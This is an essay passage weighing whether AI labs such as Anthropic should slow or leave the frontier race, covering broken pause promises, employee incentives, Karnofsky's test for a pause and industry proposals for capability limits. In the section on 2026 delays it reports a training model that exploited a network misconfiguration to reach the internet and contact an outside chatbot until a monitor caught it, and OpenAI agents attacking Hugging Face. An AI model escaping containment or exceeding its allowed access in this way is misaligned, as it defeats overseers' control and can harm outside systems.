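Critics argue that Anthropic speeds up the race it deplores. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic leads its rivals to race toward both superintelligence and better safety practices, which is a bad trade if even the best practices are far from adequate.

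Amodei replies that AI's dangers depend on how people build it, and that careful developers can make those dangers very small. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends largely on whether he is right. If good engineering can make superintelligence safe, a developer that spreads good engineering may do far more good than harm, even if it brings the technology forward by a year. But if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, the lost year could matter more than anything the developer teaches its rivals.

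Critics who raise the issue of trust object to the abandoned promise to pause. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on that promise, and that breaking it makes it harder for labs and governments to trust each other later. The loss of trust matters most for the conditional commitments that could end a race. In the stopping game described earlier, a lab needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will stop, and it will be less sure of a rival that has changed its rules before.

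Anthropic's defenders answer that the old promise was a mistake. A board member wrote that the company should not be tying itself to the mast, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, thinks that public goals work better than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of its new goals in October, nearly three months early, by completing an automated system for finding holes in its safeguards against biological weapons. But Anthropic chose that goal because it seemed achievable. A company most wants to revise a promise to pause when keeping it is painful, which is also when the promise is most useful.

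Even thezvi gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. The new conditional promises may also be easier to believe than the old one, because a company loses less by matching its rivals' safeguards than by stopping alone.

### Money and colleagues

Employees who own shares in an AI company lose money if it drops out of the race. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 when the company went public in November 2026 and were trading near $99 at the end of the month, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A company's leaders usually own the most shares and have the most influence over whether it drops out.

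Carlsmith took this conflict of interest seriously. When he joined, he planned to accept shares for the time being, arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, and reconsider as he learned more. He wanted the money partly to give away and partly for his own freedom and family. Planning to give the shares away does not remove the conflict, since a donor also wants them to be worth more. Paying safety staff only in cash would reduce it, but they could still fear losing their jobs.

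One of his future colleagues argued that shares barely affected his own judgment compared with wanting a stable job and not wanting to hurt anyone's feelings. This may well be true, but it is hardly reassuring, because employees of an AI company who like their colleagues have another reason to believe the company should continue.

A developer's bias toward staying in the race is a reason to have someone without a stake check its case for staying, though the bias does not show that the case is wrong. Anthropic's policy requires that some risk reports be reviewed by outsiders with no financial interest in the company. These reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the company's leaders still decide whether to go ahead.

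### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith is an unusual defender of working at Anthropic because he agrees with much of what its critics say. He spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, studying the risks of advanced AI, then joined Anthropic to help decide the character and values of its model, Claude. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in that.

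He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem in time. In his view, cures for diseases and economic growth do not currently justify the danger, and the only possible justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

These views are consistent, but they make the case for Anthropic depend on what its rivals do. If the others stopped, or if governments could make them stop, Carlsmith's justification for building superintelligence would no longer hold. He supports a global halt of the right kind until people understand much better how to build superintelligence safely. He thinks it possible that Anthropic should one day drop out even if nobody else does, and work instead on advocacy or on safety research that it shares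 freely. He wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out if that became the right choice.

Carlsmith considers an argument that Anthropic might have to stop now. Some decision theorists think that people who race only because they expect others to race should instead follow the policy they want everyone to follow. If several people reason the same way, each one's decision is evidence of what the others will decide, even if they never communicate. On this view, a developer that wants everyone to stop should stop.

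He answers that this works only among developers who reason alike. Some companies in the race, and some that might enter it, seem determined to go ahead even if the rest agree to hold back. Anthropic would learn nothing about what those companies will do from its own decision to stop, so it cannot treat its choice as a choice for everyone.

This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic must stop whatever its rivals are like, but it leaves open whether stopping would influence anyone. If two of Anthropic's three closest rivals would reach the same decision as Anthropic, it would be choosing between a race of four and a single reckless developer with no close competitor. The lone developer would have less reason to hurry, but it would also be the least careful of the four. Which option is safer depends on how much of the danger comes from haste and how much from bad judgment.

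The policy a developer should want everyone to follow may also be a commitment to stop if the others verifiably do, which gives a reckless rival no advantage. Carlsmith's objection therefore counts against stopping alone but not against pressing hard for a joint halt and preparing for one. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei treated it as settled that others would go ahead regardless, a claim thezvi criticized in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By September the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace, so anyone relying on that claim should at least check whether it is still true.

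### What would a pause accomplish?

Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that if he ran an AI company, no particular level of capability would determine whether he stopped. If he had strong evidence that a very capable AI was not trying to take over, he would see no good reason to pause. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would leave the race and do safety research. In uncertain cases between these, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. It might persuade the public, the government and other companies that the danger was real, or people might laugh at the company and carry on.

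Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the company keeps going and 10 percent if it pauses and the others follow. If they ignore the pause, the risk is 22 percent, because the most careful developer has left. The pause then reduces the risk on average if the others have more than about a 17 percent chance of following. If being ignored raised the risk to 30 percent, that chance would have to be above 50 percent.

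Karnofsky's test is a sensible way to judge a pause, because it accounts for both the warning a pause would send and the harm of leaving the race to others. But a company that applies it has to predict how people would react to a pause it would rather not make, and it can easily be too pessimistic. If several companies apply the test at once, each could decide to continue because it expects the others to. The answer also depends partly on a company's record, because people are more likely to take a pause seriously if the company has kept promises even when doing so hurt it.

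Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi asks how the company would find this out, and why anyone should expect it to stop then. Amodei could make the promise more credible by naming the evidence that would change his mind and letting outsiders judge whether it had appeared.

### Two companies slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026 without waiting for a general agreement. OpenAI paused some work in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also had early evidence that its next model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

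OpenAI paused again in September. On September 20, a research model in training exploited a mistake in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. It used this access to contact an outside chatbot, and a second model monitoring the training caught it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on October 1, with those models cut off from the live internet.

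During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the company's security. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Staff who moved to security work found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's systems.

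The companies have not published how much these delays hurt them. OpenAI mentions only a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The last column of the table uses the earlier calculation for a complete halt, so it gives a rough upper limit.

| Delay in 2026 | Length | Largest lead a rival could gain in task length |
|---|---|---|
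| OpenAI, some training, August | 2 weeks | 9% |
| OpenAI, most capable models, September | 11 days | 7% |
| Anthropic, next model, November to January | At least 6 weeks | 30% for 6 weeks |

The real losses were probably smaller, because other research continued. OpenAI may also have had a use for the spare chips. Earlier in September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because it was short of computing power.

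These delays are evidence that a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for good, because OpenAI had a specific fault to fix and could restart once it had done so. A company that found its models were deceiving it, and did not know how to prevent this, would have no obvious date for resuming.

Critics also think the steps are far too small. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve later ones. The law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI began rapidly improving itself, so waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks. He had earlier compared AI development to driving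 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop instead of slowing down a little. The comparison holds if nobody can tell where the edge is, but Amodei thinks testing can show developers enough of the road ahead.

### Limits for everyone

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even an AI with good values could slip out of human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the two also reject a race with one winner and say they would rather never build superintelligence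 than surrender humanity's control over its future.

They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A model that typically gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed the idea a week earlier, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

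Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure is easy to game and leaves out much of what makes a model capable. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A lab could then make its models more dangerous without appearing to approach the limit.

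An enforceable limit would remove the best argument for racing, because less careful developers would have to stop at the limit too. OpenAI's proposal is not enforceable yet. Diario TI notes that it leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it and what would happen to a lab that did not. Amodei's proposal, published a few hours earlier, relies on the law instead. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. The law would bind developers that never volunteered, but Congress would have to pass it, and it would not apply in China.

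### The employee's question

Whether a company should leave the race is a different question from whether a person should leave the company. If Anthropic closed, thousands of researchers and a large part of the market would move elsewhere, and governments would notice, whereas a company usually replaces a single researcher who resigns.

Working at a company that does more harm than good can be defensible. Carlsmith accepts that employees generally strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so people who join a harmful company should expect to do harm. But there are exceptions, such as a researcher at a reckless lab who invents a way of detecting deceptive models that every other lab then adopts. Carlsmith says he knows people who do good at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. He adds that good results don't settle whether taking part is morally permissible,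 though he thinks it is in these cases. People who appeal to this exception should be able to say what they do that a replacement would not.

It can also be right to leave a company that does more good than harm. Carlsmith thinks that if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be because he could do more good elsewhere. Anthropic already has so many safety researchers that one more may add less there than in a government or nonprofit, and its employees may all share its mistakes. An engineer whose work mainly makes models more capable may be speeding up the race even if the company as a whole makes it safer. Others may leave because they cannot in good conscience build the technology, whatever the company's record.

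### Speaking from inside

Some people who accept Carlsmith's reasons for joining think those reasons commit him to saying more in public. If employees believe that no private company should be allowed to impose such a risk on everyone, they can say so to lawmakers and voters, and press their employer to do the same. Because employees know the technology, listeners are less likely to dismiss them as ignorant. If they say nothing, outsiders may take their working there as an endorsement of the race.

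Carlsmith meets part of this demand. He published his estimate of the danger partly to show how limited his endorsement of Anthropic was. He and the company agreed that he could write freely about AI as long as he spoke only for himself, although he needs approval to write about his own work there. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he found he could not write as he wanted. But he had not signed a public statement that calls for banning superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. He said he might still sign, but wanted to think more about the requirement for public support.

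Insiders have reasons to be selective about when they speak out. A company that warns of disaster with every new model may be ignored when the danger is greatest. Employees also know secrets that they cannot reveal, and they may lose the influence they stayed for if they publicly attack a colleague's project. But most of what critics ask them to say involves no secrets. Anthropic also promises in its policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

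An employee who thinks the race is reckless, and stays only because others would race anyway, has more reason than most people to say so publicly. The race is more likely to continue if everyone who would prefer to stop keeps quiet.
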